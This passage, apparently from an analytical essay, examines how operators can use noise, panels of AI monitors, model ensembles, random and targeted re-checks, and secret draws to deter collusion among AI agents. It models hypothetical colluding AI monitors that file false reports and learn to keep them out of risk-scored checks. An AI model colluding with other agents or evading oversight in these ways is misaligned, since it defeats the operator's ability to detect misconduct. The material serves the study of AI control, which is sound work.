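Small random errors in a seller's own price cost it little, because profit hardly changes near the best price. Suppose both sellers in the standard market charge the competitive price, and one of them randomly charges a little more or less. Errors of 5 cents cost it 1 percent of its profit, errors of 10 cents cost 4 percent, and errors of 20 cents cost 16 percent. Customers gain slightly overall, since they can buy more when the price is low.

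Noise in shared market data also hurts honest sellers and their customers, so Zhang sets an upper limit on it. In securities markets, whoever places random orders loses money on them, and the orders can make prices less informative.

Noise that does little harm to honest agents may not protect much against collusion. In the earlier example of a marketplace that publishes a signal of cheating, coin flips had to replace about 62 percent of the signals before very patient sellers gave up colluding. That much noise would also make the signals lose most of their value to an honest seller that relied on them.

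### False alarms

The main drawback of letting any member of a panel of monitors raise an alarm is that the panel flags more innocent cases. Suppose each of ten monitors flags 5 percent of innocent cases, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a given innocent case is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Requiring more alarms reduces this number but makes collusion easier. The table again assumes that each monitor independently has a 20 percent chance of being honest, and that honest monitors report all real misconduct.

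| Alarms needed to investigate | Innocent cases flagged | Misconduct missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 38% |
| 3 | 1% | 68% |

The burden on investigators depends on how common misconduct is. If it occurs in 100 of 10,000 cases, a panel that flags a case after one alarm catches 89 of the 100 and also flags about 3,970 innocent cases. If the panel requires two alarms, it catches 62 and flags about 850 innocent cases. False alarms also burden the people whose innocent work is held up during an investigation.

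Requiring stronger evidence from each monitor can work better than requiring monitors to agree. Suppose each monitor gives every case a suspicion score with bell-shaped errors, and misconduct raises the score by 2.5 standard deviations. If each monitor's alarm goes off in 5 percent of innocent cases, an honest monitor catches 80 percent of misconduct. A panel that needs two alarms to act catches 49 percent and flags 9 percent of innocent cases. If the operator instead cuts each monitor's false alarm rate to 0.5 percent and acts on any single alarm, the panel catches 63 percent and flags only 5 percent of innocent cases. The two-alarm rule catches less misconduct because it needs two honest monitors, and this panel often has only one.

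Mixing models also increases false alarms, because the monitors' errors overlap less. If the ten monitors make the same false alarms half the time, they flag 23 percent of innocent cases instead of 40. But if they also share a disposition to collude or report half the time, they miss 45 percent of misconduct instead of 11.

### Accuracy lost by mixing models

An operator that needs one answer from a panel, rather than a list of alarms, usually takes a majority vote. With three models, the vote is wrong whenever at least two of them are. Suppose the best model is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 80 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the vote is right 92.8 percent of the time, more often than the best model. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.36 and all three models are wrong on 5 percent of questions, the vote is right only 87.6 percent of the time, because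 the weaker models outvote the best one when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong.

Recent measurements mostly show a loss of accuracy. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three sets of questions. The trio's vote beat its best member in 10 percent of trios on one set, 5 percent on another and less than 1 percent on the third. On average, the vote was less accurate than the best member by 3.7, 2.7 and 7.1 points respectively. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because an operator doesn't know in advance which model will do best. When Kim chose each trio's best model using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote did better more often, but still in no more than 16 percent of trios.

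The loss can be larger on hard questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that, across 455 trios, voting lowered scores by 10 points on a hard set of questions and by 2 on an easy one. Panels of judges show similar losses. Kohli's nine judges together scored 77.7 percent on one dataset and 88.7 percent on another, while the best single judge on each scored 84.2 and 91.2 percent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models scored up to 12.8 points below the most accurate judge.

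Adding still more models doesn't seem to help. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined up to 23 models on difficult science questions and found that larger mixed pools nearly always did worse than their best member. Groups from a single model family lost the least and occasionally gained. This is a problem for an operator that mixes families to prevent collusion, because the group that loses the least accuracy may also be the one whose members are most alike.

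Much of the loss comes from adding weak models rather than different ones. When Chen compared models of similar quality, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points on average. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, gave one model the answers of three others before it answered 200 questions. It got 46.5 percent right alone, 41.5 percent with answers from three weaker models, and 62.0 percent with answers from three stronger ones. The stronger models also had far more room to reason, so the improvement is little evidence about the effect of diversity itself.

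The size of the loss also depends on what mixing models is compared with. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), merging answers from six different models scored 59.1 on a test of following instructions, which was better than one answer from the best model (53.1) but worse than merging six answers from that model (65.7). Similarly, *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) found that voting worked better when one model answered several wordings of a question than when several models answered it. Neither asking one model repeatedly nor rewording the question would help against a model that is itself inclined to collude.

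An operator can avoid most of this loss by letting the strongest model give the answer and using the others only to raise objections, but some of those objections will be false alarms.

### Random checks or targeted ones

Much of the effort in random checks goes to places where nothing is wrong. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a program that focused on dangerous workplaces but chose some of its inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to pick the workplaces where an inspection would help most. The same researchers put the difference at up to 16,000 injured workers and nearly $1 billion over a decade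 in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024).

Random inspections in California still cut injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, according to the same article. Random inspections also provide the data that targeting needs. Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used surveys of taxpayers' compliance to update the formulas that pick returns for audit.

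Without such data, an agency may not notice that its targeting has stopped working. TIGTA, the inspector general for US tax administration, found that in most classes of return, those with the highest risk scores did not lead to larger tax assessments than those with lower scores. The IRS disagreed with the resulting recommendations and said its research data support the scores. One of the agency's own measures can also make its targeting look better than it is. GAO, the watchdog of the US Congress, notes that the IRS tries to limit the share of audits that yield no extra revenue, but that it counts an audit as successful if the taxpayer fails to respond.

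Colluding AI agents might adapt to targeted checks faster than a factory can. Suppose monitors submit 1,000 reports, 20 of them false, and the operator can re-check 100. A risk score marks 50 reports as suspicious, and these include half of the false ones. Checking 100 reports at random finds two false ones on average, while checking all 50 suspicious reports and 50 of the others at random finds between 10 and 11. But if the monitors learn what raises the score and keep all their false reports out of the suspicious group, the split finds only about one on average, fully random checks still find two, and checking only suspicious reports finds none.

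### Published odds and secret draws

Security games, a branch of game theory that deals with patrols and inspections, combine the two approaches. The inspector checks risky places more often but leaves no place entirely safe for a cheater. The odds can be public as long as each day's draw stays secret.

For example, suppose two AI monitors, A and B, are colluding and can submit one false report a day between them. A false report is worth 10 to them if it comes from A and 5 if it comes from B, and they lose 5 if the operator catches it. The operator can re-check one monitor a day and picks A with probability x. The colluders can expect

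- 10 − 15x from a false report by A
- 10x − 5 from a false report by B.

At x = 0.6, both are worth 1, and no other value of x leaves the colluders with less. The operator can publish the 60 percent figure because the colluders cannot use it to gain more than 1. If they learned each day's draw in advance, they would always use the monitor the operator was not checking and gain 7 a day on average. To make cheating unprofitable, the operator must re-check A on at least two thirds of days and B on at least half, which takes about 17 percent more checks.

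People selected by a secret draw may suspect that it wasn't random. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) began after a news outlet reported that supposedly random IRS audits might not have been. An operator can make its draws easier to verify by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a secret number in advance. After the monitors submit their reports, the operator combines the secret number with an unpredictable public number, such as a lottery result, to decide which reports to check. It later reveals the secret number so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

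Users still can't predict what will happen in their own case. If an operator delays 5 percent of transactions for random checks, a person with one urgent transaction can't plan for the delay the way a company with thousands of transactions can.

To reproduce a decision, an operator has to store the models' outputs as well as the random numbers, because language models can answer the same question differently even without deliberate noise. When Kim repeated a sample of questions, 3 to 4 percent of the answers changed even at temperature 0. If a decision depends on ten such answers and they change independently, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one will differ on a second run.

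Noise also gives a cheater an excuse. Suppose an operator forces each pricing agent to cut its price at random in 5 percent of rounds, and one agent secretly makes extra cuts, bringing its total to 8 percent. An honest agent would have about a 13 percent chance of making eight or more cuts in 100 rounds, so eight cuts are weak evidence of cheating. But an honest agent would be very unlikely to make 80 cuts in 1,000 rounds. A record of the forced cuts would show which cuts the agent chose to make, but the operator has to keep it from the other agents. If they could read it, they would know which price cuts to forgive, and the noise would no longer protect against collusion.
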